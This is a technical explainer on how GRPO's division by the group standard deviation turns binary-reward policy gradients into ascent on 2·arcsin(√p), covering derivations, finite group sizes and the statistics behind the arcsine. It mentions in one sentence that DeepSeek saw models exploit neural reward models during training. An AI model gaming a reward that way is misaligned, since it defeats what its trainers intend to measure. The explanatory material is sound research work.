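# Standard-deviation normalisation in policy gradients and the arcsine objective for binary rewards

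## Policy gradients with right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on questions whose answers a program (the checker) can mark right or wrong. The model answers each question several times, and a training rule uses the marks to adjust the model's parameters so that right answers become more likely. The best-known rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes each answer's weight by subtracting the average mark for the question from the answer's mark, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the question's marks. Without the division, training would maximise the average of p, the probability of a right answer, across questions. Because the standard deviation differs from question to question, dividing by it changes what training maximises. With many answers per question, the objective becomes the average of 2·arcsin(√p).

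Suppose a model gives eight answers to a maths question and one of them is correct. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with mean 0.125 and standard deviation 0.331. Subtracting the mean gives the correct answer a weight of +0.875 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.125. Dividing by 0.331 turns these into about +2.65 and −0.38. The signs and the seven-to-one ratio stay the same, so for this one question the division changes only the size of the step.

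A second question has four correct answers out of eight. Its centred weights are +0.5 and −0.5, and dividing them by its standard deviation of 0.5 gives +1 and −1. Division therefore multiplies the first question's weights by 3.02 and the second's by 2, so the first question counts about 50% more relative to the second than it did before.

### The success probability and the usual goal

A language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a question x. It writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the checker marks only the finished text. We can therefore treat the whole answer as a single action drawn from π(· | x). *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argues for this simplification, and in its experiments with learned rewards, the methods that used it did better than those that treated each token as a separate action.

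The checker gives a reward R(y) of 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to any other. In mathematics it typically compares the final answer with a reference, and for code it runs tests. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used about the barest rule possible: 1 if the response contains the correct final answer, 0 otherwise, whatever the reasoning in between. The success probability of the model on question x is the total probability of the answers that the checker accepts, which is also the expected reward:

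p(x) = Σ R(y) π(y | x) = E[R(y)],

with the sum running over all possible answers. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, set the problem up in this way, and it is a convenient form because everything about the model that matters to the checker is in one number per question.

The usual stated goal is to maximise the average of p(x) over the questions. This average is the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen question correctly in one attempt. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) start from this goal in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, as do Liu and colleagues.

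Evaluators often report something else, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

Pass@1 is p itself, and a model with p = 1/8 on a question has a pass@8 of about 0.66. For larger k, pass@k is a curved function of p, steep where p is small and nearly flat where p is close to 1, so a model can gain a good deal on average pass@k while gaining little on average p. Because of this curvature, putting the observed share of right answers into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They instead compute the chance that k answers, drawn without replacement from those sampled, include at least one right answer. With one right answer in eight samples, their method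 gives a pass@4 of 0.5, while the naive one gives 0.41.

### The REINFORCE gradient

To raise p by gradient ascent, a trainer needs its derivative with respect to θ. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the parameters, so

∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x).

The sum runs over every text the model could write, which rules out computing it directly. The way round this is an identity from elementary calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, hence ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting gives

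∇p = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) s(y)], where s(y) = ∇log π(y | x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model itself, so sampling can estimate it. The vector s(y) is the score of the answer: the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. With G sampled answers to the question (the group, of group size G), the estimate is

g = (1/G) Σ R_i s_i.

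This is the REINFORCE estimator from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Its average over random groups is exactly ∇p. The checker can be any program, since it doesn't need to be differentiable.

When rewards are 0 or 1, each right answer contributes its score to the estimator, just as it would if a person had supplied it as an example for supervised training, and each wrong answer contributes nothing. The drawback, as Davis and Recht note, is that the model has to produce the examples. In the eight-answer case, REINFORCE takes a step towards the one correct answer and makes no use of the other seven.

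### Baselines

Ignoring the wrong answers is wasteful, and the estimate is noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward before multiplying by the score. This leaves the average update alone because scores average to zero:

E[s(y)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Therefore E[b s(y)] = b E[s(y)] = 0, and E[(R(y) − b) s(y)] is still ∇p. This argument requires b to be independent of the answer whose score it multiplies, but b may depend on the question and the current state of the model.

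A model with a single parameter shows that a baseline can either reduce or increase the variance of the gradient estimate. Let p be the logistic function of θ, so that the score is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. At p = 1/2 without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of 1/2 half the time and 0 the other half. With a baseline of b = 1/2, every sample gives exactly 1/4, which is the true gradient. But at p = 0.9, a baseline of 0.9 raises the variance of the single-sample estimate from 0.0009 to 0.058. Williams's results gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another, and he reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with a running average works better. The theory does guarantee that a legitimate baseline leaves the objective unchanged.

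The number that ends up multiplying the score, here R_i − b, is the advantage of the answer.

### GRPO and the reasons for it

Before GRPO, the usual choice for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO to do without that network. They gave three reasons. A value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it costs a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because usually only the last token of an answer receives a reward while the value model has to be accurate at every token. And the rewards in their experiments came from a reward model, a network that scores answers; since such networks usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, comparing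 answers within a group suits them. Their advantage for answer i is

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (The full method also clips large changes in probability and penalises drift from a reference model, neither of which enters this formula.)

All three reasons support using the group mean as the baseline, but none bears on dividing by σ. Shao and colleagues introduce this step as a normalisation and give no argument for it. They may have wanted to put scores on a common scale, because a learned reward model's scores have no natural unit and their spread may vary between questions for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Marks of 0 and 1 don't need this, since they are already on a common scale.

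DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, kept the formula despite the change of reward when training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. The company used fixed rules instead of a reward model because it had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. The rules gave equal weight to correctness and adherence to a prescribed format, so the reward was strictly binary only among answers with the same format score.

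For purely right-or-wrong rewards the formula simplifies. If k of the G answers are right, then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G−k))/G, and the advantage takes just two values:

right answers: √((G−k)/k)
wrong answers: −√(k/(G−k)).

Setting k = 1 and G = 8 gives √7 and −1/√7, the +2.65 and −0.38 of the opening example. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every centred reward is zero, so the group gives no update. Since σ is also zero, implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

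### Centring without dividing

Two other methods subtract a group baseline and stop there. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean reward of the other answers in its group:

A_i = R_i − b_i, where b_i = (sum of the other G−1 rewards) / (G−1).

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) proposed taking several samples per input and using them as baselines for one another in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) later credited the baseline formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016) in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*. Ahmadian and colleagues applied this baseline to language models. Because b_i leaves out the answer's own reward, it is independent of that answer, and the baseline argument applies without adjustment.

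The other method is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", from Liu and colleagues. It takes GRPO and removes the division by σ, along with a separate division by the length of the answer, leaving A_i = R_i − μ. At first sight this breaks the rule about baselines, since μ includes R_i and so depends on the very answer whose score it multiplies. A line of algebra shows that the damage is harmless. The rewards in the group sum to R_i + (G−1) b_i, so

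μ = (R_i + (G−1) b_i) / G, and therefore R_i − μ = ((G−1)/G) (R_i − b_i).

Subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage times (G−1)/G. On average the mean-centred update is therefore (G−1)/G times ∇p, which is 7/8 of the true gradient for groups of eight and 15/16 for groups of sixteen. The shrinkage is the same for every question, and a slightly larger learning rate cancels it. The advantages in the two example groups make the pattern visible:

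| Rule | One right of eight (right / wrong) | Four right of eight (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| RLOO | 1 / −0.143 | 0.571 / −0.571 |
| Mean-centred (Dr. GRPO) | 0.875 / −0.125 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| GRPO | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1 / −1 |

RLOO differs from the mean-centred rule by a factor of 8/7 in both columns, while GRPO differs from it by a factor of 3.02 in one column and 2 in the other.

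Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, conclude that dividing by σ is the only step in the GRPO advantage that changes the objective. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also remark that this division makes GRPO a biased estimator of ∇p. Practitioners have sometimes given it less importance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the practical difference between GRPO and RLOO mainly to clipping and the handling of the drift penalty. Both do differ, but neither changes the advantage, so given the algebra above, the division deserves at least as much attention.

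### A factor that varies between questions

Reinforcement learning methods commonly rescale advantages. Liu and colleagues point out that they usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, so all the questions in the batch share one divisor. GRPO computes a divisor for each question, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, whose answers nearly all receive the same reward. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias.

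In the original theory of REINFORCE, Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of the expected reward. His proof assumes that the step-size factor does not depend on the input, so that it can be taken outside the average over inputs. A factor of 1/σ varies from question to question and cannot be taken outside, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make the update lower the average of p. In a made-up example with a single parameter and two questions, A has p = 1/2 and B has p = 1/8. Raising the parameter slightly increases p on A at a rate of 1 and lowers p on B at a rate of 0.7. The sum of the two rates is positive, so the mean-centred update raises the parameter on average, and the average of p goes up. Dividing each question's contribution by its long-run standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), changes A's contribution to 2 and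 B's to about −2.1. The sum is now negative, so the update lowers the parameter on average, and the average of p falls.

Real models have billions of parameters, and most questions probably do not conflict so directly. Still, an update that can lower the average of p is not gradient ascent on that average. A factor common to all questions would change only the size of the step, but a factor that depends on p can also change its direction.

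## How the division turns success probability into its arcsine

If the GRPO update is not gradient ascent on the average of p, it may be gradient ascent on another objective. The easiest way to find out is to let the group size G grow without limit. For each question, the share of right answers in a group then converges to p and the group standard deviation converges to a fixed value, so a short calculation is enough to find the objective.

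### The derivation

A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so E[R²] = E[R] = p. Its variance is therefore

E[R²] − (E[R])² = p − p² = p(1−p),

and its standard deviation is σ = √(p(1−p)). In the limit, GRPO multiplies the score s of each answer by (R − p)/√(p(1−p)). All answers to the question share this denominator, so it can move outside the average over answers:

E[(R − p) s / √(p(1−p))] = (E[R s] − p E[s]) / √(p(1−p)) = ∇p / √(p(1−p)).

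The last step uses E[R s] = ∇p and E[s] = 0, which come from the REINFORCE and baseline arguments. The denominator depends on the model's parameters through p, but the trainer computes it from the marks and treats it as a constant, so its derivative does not enter the update.

It remains to find a function h(p) with this gradient. By the chain rule, ∇h(p) = h′(p) ∇p, so the function must satisfy

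h′(p) = 1/√(p(1−p)).

To integrate, write p = sin²φ, with φ between 0 and π/2. Then 1−p = cos²φ, so √(p(1−p)) = sin φ cos φ, while dp = 2 sin φ cos φ dφ. The sines and cosines cancel:

h(p) = ∫ dp/√(p(1−p)) = ∫ 2 dφ = 2φ = 2·arcsin(√p),

up to a constant that has no effect on the gradient. Averaged over questions, the GRPO update is therefore gradient ascent on the average of 2·arcsin(√p). This h is the implicit objective of the training rule, and its slope w(p) = h′(p) is the difficulty weight, which measures how much a small gain in p counts at each level of p. Davis and Recht run the calculation in the other direction: they differentiate 2·arcsin(√p) and arrive at GRPO's advantage. Either way, the result replaces the mean and standard deviation of the group with their long-run values and ignores the small constant that implementations add to the denominator.

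With many parameters, multiplying ∇p by an arbitrary positive function of θ usually produces a vector field that is not the gradient of any function, so training would have no objective. In GRPO, the factor for each question depends on θ only through that question's own p, so the rescaled gradient is still the gradient of a function.

This explains why dividing by the standard deviation made the update lower the parameter in the earlier example, where questions A and B conflicted. Lowering the parameter reduces the average of p but increases the average of the arcsine.

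### The shape of the new objective

| p | h(p) = 2·arcsin(√p) | h(p) as a share of its maximum, π | w(p) = 1/√(p(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 10.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.451 | 0.144 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.571 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 2.691 | 0.856 | 4.59 |

The function rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1. It is steep at both ends and flattest in the middle. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.251 to the objective, the same gain as raising it from 0.5 to about 0.624.

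Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.251, the same as raising it from 0.01 to 0.05. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that 2·arcsin(√p) equals arcsin(2p−1) plus a constant. This explains the symmetry, because replacing p with 1−p only flips the sign of arcsin(2p−1). Unlike pass@k, the arcsine objective therefore gives nearly solved questions as much weight as hard ones, and more than questions of middling difficulty.

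The weight grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1, though the objective stays finite. The update is the weight times ∇p, which tends to be small at these extremes, so the update can be small even when the weight is large. In the one-parameter logistic model, the derivative of p is p(1−p). Multiplying it by the weight gives √(p(1−p)), which still shrinks to zero at both ends, but more slowly than p(1−p).

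### Why the formula's own value says nothing

GRPO's stated objective does not contain the arcsine. Apart from clipping and the drift penalty, it averages the advantages, each multiplied by the ratio of the sampled text's probability under the current parameters to its probability under the parameters that generated it. When the current parameters generated the answers, every ratio is 1 and the objective equals the average advantage.

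That average is always zero, however good or poor the model is, because subtracting the group mean makes the rewards sum to zero, and dividing them all by the same number keeps the sum at zero. In the group with one right answer out of eight, the advantages sum to 2.65 − 7 × 0.38, which is zero apart from rounding. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the expression therefore becomes identically zero if the current model replaces the older one everywhere, including in the sampling, so it cannot be the objective that GRPO maximises.

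The slope of the expression can still be nonzero. A trainer differentiates the expression while holding the sampled answers and their advantages fixed, so the derivative of each ratio is the score of the answer. Similarly, the line c·(θ − θ₀) is zero at θ₀ but has slope c there. Each training step builds a new line of this kind around the current parameters and follows its slope. To find the objective that the whole sequence of steps climbs, one has to integrate these slopes over all parameter values, as the derivation above did. The expression's value on fresh samples doesn't show whether the model is improving, so progress has to be measured from the rewards themselves.

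### Rewards other than 0 and 1

Some checkers give −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one. The arcsine result is the same for these and for any other pair of values, provided that the right answer gets the higher one. Let a wrong answer earn a and a right answer earn b, with b > a, so that the reward is a + (b−a)R, where R is the usual mark of 0 or 1. The mean becomes a + (b−a)p and the standard deviation becomes (b−a)√(p(1−p)). Subtracting the mean removes a, and dividing by the standard deviation removes b−a:

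(b−a)(R − p) / ((b−a)√(p(1−p))) = (R − p)/√(p(1−p)).

With rewards of −1 and +1 and p = 1/8, for example, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.661. A right answer gets (1 + 0.75)/0.661 = 2.65, the same as before.

Under the mean-centred update, by contrast, changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 doubles every advantage. This is harmless when it applies to all questions. But a designer could vary reward size on purpose, for instance by offering ten points for solving an important question and one point for the rest. The mean-centred update would then give the important question ten times the weight, whereas GRPO would cancel the difference.

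The cancellation requires rewards to take only two values. A common way to keep a model near its starting point is to subtract a drift penalty from each answer's reward. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when the trainer does this before standardising. The penalties change the group's mean and standard deviation, so the update no longer climbs the arcsine of p minus an average penalty. The order would not matter for a linear objective. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantage from the right-or-wrong marks alone and add the penalty afterwards. They conclude that the division is part of the objective and should not be treated as a numerical rescaling.

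### A general rule for weighting right and wrong answers

The GRPO calculation is one case of a rule that Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove for a broad class of methods. For each question, these methods take the average score of the right answers and the average score of the wrong answers, and combine the two:

update = ω₊(u) × (average score of right answers) − ω₋(u) × (average score of wrong answers).

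Here u is the share of answers that are right, and ω₊ and ω₋ are whatever functions of u the method implies.

With many samples, both averages have simple limits. The expectation E[R s] counts the scores of right answers and puts zero for the wrong ones, so it equals p times the average score of a right answer. Since E[R s] is also ∇p, the average score of a right answer is ∇p/p. The average over all answers is zero, so the wrong answers must balance the right ones, and their average score is −∇p/(1−p). Both averages lie along the same line in parameter space and point in opposite directions. Substituting them into the update gives

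(ω₊(p)/p + ω₋(p)/(1−p)) ∇p,

and so the implicit objective satisfies

h′(u) = ω₊(u)/u + ω₋(u)/(1−u).

REINFORCE without a baseline is the simplest test of the rule. It adds up the scores of the right answers and divides by the group size, so ω₊(u) = u and ω₋(u) = 0. The rule then gives h′(u) = 1 and hence h(u) = u, which is the plain success probability, as expected.

For GRPO, a right answer has advantage √((1−u)/u), and right answers make up a share u of the group, so ω₊(u) = u√((1−u)/u) = √(u(1−u)). The wrong answers have advantage −√(u/(1−u)) and make up a share 1−u, which gives the same expression for ω₋(u). Then

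h′(u) = √(u(1−u)) × (1/u + 1/(1−u)) = 1/√(u(1−u)),

which is the slope of 2·arcsin(√u).

| Rule | ω₊(u) | ω₋(u) | h′(u) | h(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | u | 0 | 1 | u |
| Mean-centred | u(1−u) | u(1−u) | 1 | u |
| GRPO | √(u(1−u)) | √(u(1−u)) | 1/√(u(1−u)) | 2·arcsin(√u) |

REINFORCE and the mean-centred update have the same objective, even though only the latter uses wrong answers, because the objective depends only on the sum of the two terms in the rule. For GRPO at p = 1/8, the right answers contribute 2.65 and the wrong ones 0.38, which sum to the difficulty weight of 3.02. In general, the right answers contribute a share 1−p of the weight. An update that dropped the wrong answers and set ω₊(u) = √(u/(1−u)) would still follow the gradient of the arcsine objective in the many-sample limit, although the noise in each step would be different.

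Thrampoulidis and colleagues also use the rule in reverse. Someone who wants to maximise the average of a chosen function h can multiply each mean-centred advantage by the slope of h at the observed share of right answers:

A_i = h′(k/G) × (R_i − k/G).

Choosing h(p) = p gives the mean-centred update. Choosing h(p) = 2·arcsin(√p) gives GRPO exactly, because its slope at k/G is one over the group standard deviation. GRPO is therefore the update for maximising the arcsine objective, with the difficulty weight estimated from the sampled group. This estimate is biased when the group is small, because the average slope at k/G differs from the slope at p.

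### Who found the result

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues described GRPO's question-level difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick later identified that bias with the slope 1/√(p(1−p)).

The arcsine appeared in two papers in October 2025. Davis and Recht wanted a single description for several popular algorithms and presented each as gradient ascent on some increasing function of the success probability. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analysed a variant of GRPO that Z. Chen and colleagues (2025) had designed to raise pass@k, and found that with many samples it maximises (2/k)·arcsin(√(pass@k)). Ordinary GRPO is the case k = 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues, whose paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, describe the work of Davis and Recht as contemporaneous and independent.

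Later papers assign credit differently. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, attribute the arcsine objective to Davis and Recht and to Mroueh (2025), whose *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* dates from March of that year. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe Mroueh's analysis as complementary, since it tracks the success probability during training with an explicit drift penalty.

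Yao and colleagues give some of the credit to Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), who worked with the average of a general function f(p) in *Reinforce-Ada* and noted that its gradient weights each question by f′(p). According to Xiong and colleagues, the note by Davis and Recht appeared at about the same time as the second version of their own preprint. Xiong and colleagues also derive GRPO's advantage in a different way. They start from the average of log p, whose slope is 1/p, and ask how many answers to sample for each question to keep the gradient noise low. Under a simplifying assumption about the size of the scores, the best number is proportional to √((1−p)/p). With that sampling, each answer's contribution must be proportional to (R − p)/√(p(1−p)), which is GRPO's advantage.

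The two accounts are compatible because they assume different sampling. When every question gets the same number of answers, this advantage follows the gradient of the arcsine objective. If harder questions instead get more answers, in proportion to √((1−p)/p), and the trainer sums all the contributions, the total weight is √((1−p)/p) × 1/√(p(1−p)) = 1/p. The same advantage then follows the gradient of the logarithm. The objective therefore depends on both the advantage formula and the number of answers each question receives.

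### The arcsine as a variance-stabilising transformation

Bay and Yearick trace this function to work in statistics by Bartlett (1936), on square-root transformations in the analysis of variance, and Anscombe (1948), on transformations of binomial and similar counts. They were addressing a problem with comparing observed proportions. Many standard methods, including analysis of variance, assume that all measurements are equally noisy, but the noise in an observed proportion depends on the underlying probability. If n independent trials each succeed with probability p, the observed share of successes, p̂, has variance p(1−p)/n. With 100 trials, the standard deviation of p̂ is 0.05 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.022 when p = 0.05.

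The remedy is a variance-stabilising transformation, a function that makes the sampling variance roughly the same whatever the true value. The delta method shows how to find one. When n is large, p̂ lies close to p, and a smooth function h is nearly a straight line over such a short distance:

h(p̂) ≈ h(p) + h′(p)(p̂ − p).

The only random term on the right is p̂ − p, so

Var(h(p̂)) ≈ h′(p)² × p(1−p)/n.

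For the right-hand side not to depend on p, h′(p) must be proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)). Taking the constant of proportionality to be 1 gives h(p) = 2·arcsin(√p) and a variance of about 1/n. With 100 trials, the standard deviation on this scale is about 0.1 for p = 0.5 and for p = 0.05 alike. (Many texts leave out the factor of 2, in which case the variance is 1/(4n).)

The arcsine appears in both GRPO's objective and the variance-stabilising transformation for proportions because both come from integrating 1/√(p(1−p)). GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a binary reward, √(p(1−p)), so its objective has slope 1/√(p(1−p)) in the success probability p. A statistician who wants the variance of an estimated proportion to stay constant as p changes needs a transformation whose slope is proportional to the same quantity.

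The stabilisation is only approximate, and it fails where p̂ is often 0 or 1. At p = 0.01 with eight trials, about 92% of samples contain no success. The variance of 2·arcsin(√p̂) is then about 0.039, less than a third of the delta-method value of 0.125. Anscombe's refinement replaces k/n inside the square root with (k + 3/8)/(n + 3/4), which brings the variance closer to its target when p is not near 0 or 1. Okonkwo and colleagues use this refinement to track how hard each question is for the model.

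The statistical result concerns the noise in an estimate of h(p), which GRPO never computes. Training depends on the noise in the gradient estimate, so the result does not imply that GRPO's gradients are equally noisy across questions of different difficulty. In the one-parameter logistic model, with the long-run mean and standard deviation in the advantage, the variance of the gradient estimate from a single answer is (1−2p)², which is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.81 at p = 0.05.

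### Distance between coins

The arcsine also has a geometric meaning. Marking an answer right or wrong is like flipping a coin that lands heads with probability p. The difference in p between two such coins is a poor measure of how easily flips can tell them apart. Over a hundred flips, coins with p = 0.50 and p = 0.54 look much alike, while a coin with p = 0.01 will usually produce visibly fewer heads than one with p = 0.05.

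Fisher information measures how much one flip reveals about p. It is the average square of the derivative, with respect to p, of the log-probability of the outcome. For heads that derivative is 1/p, and for tails it is −1/(1−p). If Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a single formula covers both cases, (Y − p)/(p(1−p)). The average square of Y − p is the variance p(1−p), so the Fisher information is

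I(p) = p(1−p) / (p(1−p))² = 1/(p(1−p)).

A flip is thus most informative about p when the coin is heavily biased, and least informative when it is fair.

To turn information into distance, one gives a small step dp the length √I(p) dp and adds up the lengths along a path. For families of distributions with several parameters, the Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest such path, as *Group invariance of f-divergences and the Fisher–Rao distance* (2026) sets out. A coin has only one parameter, so the shortest path from p to q runs straight through the values in between, and its length is

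∫ dt/√(t(1−t)) = |2·arcsin(√q) − 2·arcsin(√p)|.

GRPO's implicit objective is therefore the Fisher–Rao distance from a coin that never lands heads to one that lands heads with the model's success probability. A coin that always lands heads is at distance π from the first. *AlphaAnything* (2026), a paper on generating images with transparency, applies the same calculation to pixel opacity.

The distance between two coins on the arcsine scale roughly determines how many flips it takes to tell them apart. After n flips, the standard error on this scale is about 1/√n, so the number of flips needed is proportional to one over the squared distance. The coins at 0.01 and 0.05 are 0.251 apart, and those at 0.50 and 0.54 are 0.080 apart. The second pair therefore takes about ten times as many flips to tell apart, although p differs by 0.04 in both pairs.

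The point with coordinates √p and √(1−p) lies on a quarter of the unit circle. Since p = sin²φ, the angle φ from the integration is the length of arc between that point and the end where p = 0. Okonkwo and colleagues point out that the Fisher information about φ is 4 everywhere on the arc. The objective is 2φ, so the many-sample update is 2∇φ for every question. GRPO therefore gives every question the same weight when changes are measured along the arc, although it favours values of p near 0 and 1 when changes are measured in p.

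Constant variance and constant Fisher information count as one advantage of the arcsine, because a scale that makes one constant also makes the other constant. The variance of the best estimate from a large sample is 1/(nI), where n is the sample size and I is the Fisher information. *Box-Cox Transformations of Correlation Matrices* (2026) warns against counting the two properties separately in the case of correlations, where the stabilising function is Fisher's z-transformation. The Fisher information here is that of a coin with bias p, not that of the language model with respect to its parameters, which the division by σ does not account for.

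### Why none of this makes the arcsine a good goal

Constant variance makes a scale useful for comparing proportions. Using that scale as a training objective also assumes that a gain in success probability is more valuable the easier it is to detect. Few people who use a model would accept that. Someone who asks a question once benefits equally from a rise of four percentage points whether it starts at 1% or at 50%, and the average of p counts the two rises equally.

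Davis and Recht ask why the arcsine should be a good scaling function and answer, "we're not sure". They see no reason to prefer any h to the plain success probability, and they doubt that the choice matters much. With only one question, every increasing h defines the same problem. With many questions, every increasing h leads to the same optimum, p = 1 on every question, if the model is flexible enough to answer them all correctly. They compare the choice to that between the logistic and hinge losses for training classifiers, neither of which is best for every task. Their argument is weaker for a model that cannot reach p = 1 on every question, or whose training stops well before it does. Such a model has to trade success on some questions against success on others, and h determines how it does so, as it did for questions A and B.

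Thrampoulidis and colleagues say that the variance-stabilising property appears in the pass@k variant because that method's designers reasoned about batches of samples whose successes follow a binomial distribution. They leave open whether stabilising the variance of a transformed reward is related to stable optimisation and, more generally, which properties of h make training go well.

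## What groups of eight or sixteen answers actually optimise

The arcsine result assumes that a question's group standard deviation, σ, has converged to √(p(1−p)). With eight answers, σ can only be 0, 0.331, 0.433, 0.484 or 0.5. The smallest nonzero value is 0.331, so dividing by σ multiplies an update by at most about 3, however rarely the model solves the question. This limits the extra weight that very hard and very easy questions can receive. For groups of eight, the exact objective lies between the success probability and the arcsine, closer to the success probability.

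### The update from a single group

Let s̄₊ be the average score of the k right answers in a group, and s̄₋ the average score of the G−k wrong ones. Bay and Yearick prove that when a group contains both kinds of answer, its GRPO update is exactly

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ = √(k(G−k))/G.

The proof only requires adding up the advantages. Each of the k right answers has advantage √((G−k)/k), so together they contribute k√((G−k)/k) s̄₊/G, which is σ s̄₊. The G−k wrong answers each have advantage −√(k/(G−k)) and together contribute −σ s̄₋. The result holds for any model and any group size.

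The mean-centred update is σ times the GRPO update, so it equals σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋). For the same difference in scores, both rules take smaller steps on lopsided groups than on evenly split ones, but the reduction is proportionally smaller under GRPO. With one right answer out of eight, the multiplier is 0.331 under GRPO and 0.109 under the mean-centred rule. With four right, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25.

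Bay and Yearick call σ the size of the learning signal. This is exactly true in the one-parameter logistic model, where s̄₊ − s̄₋ is always 1. In a larger model, the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋ also varies from group to group, so σ alone does not determine how far the parameters move.

### Averaging over groups

To find the objective, we need the average of g over all the groups that the model might produce. A right answer has average score ∇p/p and a wrong one −∇p/(1−p), and knowing k does not change either average. In a mixed group, the average of s̄₊ − s̄₋ is therefore

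∇p/p + ∇p/(1−p) = ∇p/(p(1−p)).

Silent groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong, have σ = 0 and contribute nothing. The average update is thus w_G(p) ∇p, with difficulty weight

w_G(p) = E[σ]/(p(1−p)).

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives essentially this proof. As G grows, E[σ] tends to √(p(1−p)) and the weight tends to 1/√(p(1−p)), as in the arcsine objective.

Davis and Recht reach the same weight by following one answer at a time. Suppose j of the other G−1 answers are right. If the answer in question is right, the group has j+1 right answers and this one gets an advantage of √((G−j−1)/(j+1)). If it is wrong, the group has j right answers and it gets −√(j/(G−j)). The gap between the two is

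c_j = √((G−j−1)/(j+1)) + √(j/(G−j)), for j = 0 to G−1.

With j fixed, the answer contributes c_j ∇p on average. The count j follows a binomial distribution, so

w_G(p) = Σ c_j C(G−1, j) p^j (1−p)^(G−1−j),

where C(G−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from G−1. This is a polynomial in p, written in what mathematicians call Bernstein form: an average of the coefficients c_j, weighted by binomial probabilities. Integrating it gives the exact objective,

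h_G(p) = (1/G) Σ c_j × (probability that at least j+1 of G answers are right).

### A cap on the weight

With G = 2, the coefficients c₀ and c₁ are both 1, so the weight is 1 at every p and the objective is p. With G = 3, all three coefficients are √2, so the objective is √2 times p. Every mixed group of two has σ = 1/2, and every mixed group of three has σ = √2/3, so dividing by σ only rescales the objective by the same factor for every question. The division changes what training maximises only when G is at least 4.

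For larger groups, the smallest nonzero σ is √(G−1)/G, when one answer differs from all the rest, and the largest possible σ is 1/2. The mean-centred weight is (G−1)/G. GRPO divides each contribution to it by a number between these two limits, so

2(G−1)/G ≤ w_G(p) ≤ √(G−1).

The weight approaches the upper limit as p goes to 0 or 1, since c₀ and c_(G−1) both equal √(G−1). Calculating the weight at a few values of p shows how far it is from the arcsine's:

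| p | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | Unlimited G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.65 | 3.87 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.61 | 3.73 | 10.05 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.71 | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.59 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 2 |

With groups of 8 answers, the weight on the gradient of the success rate p is about 1.4 times as large when p is near 0 or 1 as when p = 0.5. With groups of 16, it is about twice as large. Under the arcsine objective, this ratio grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

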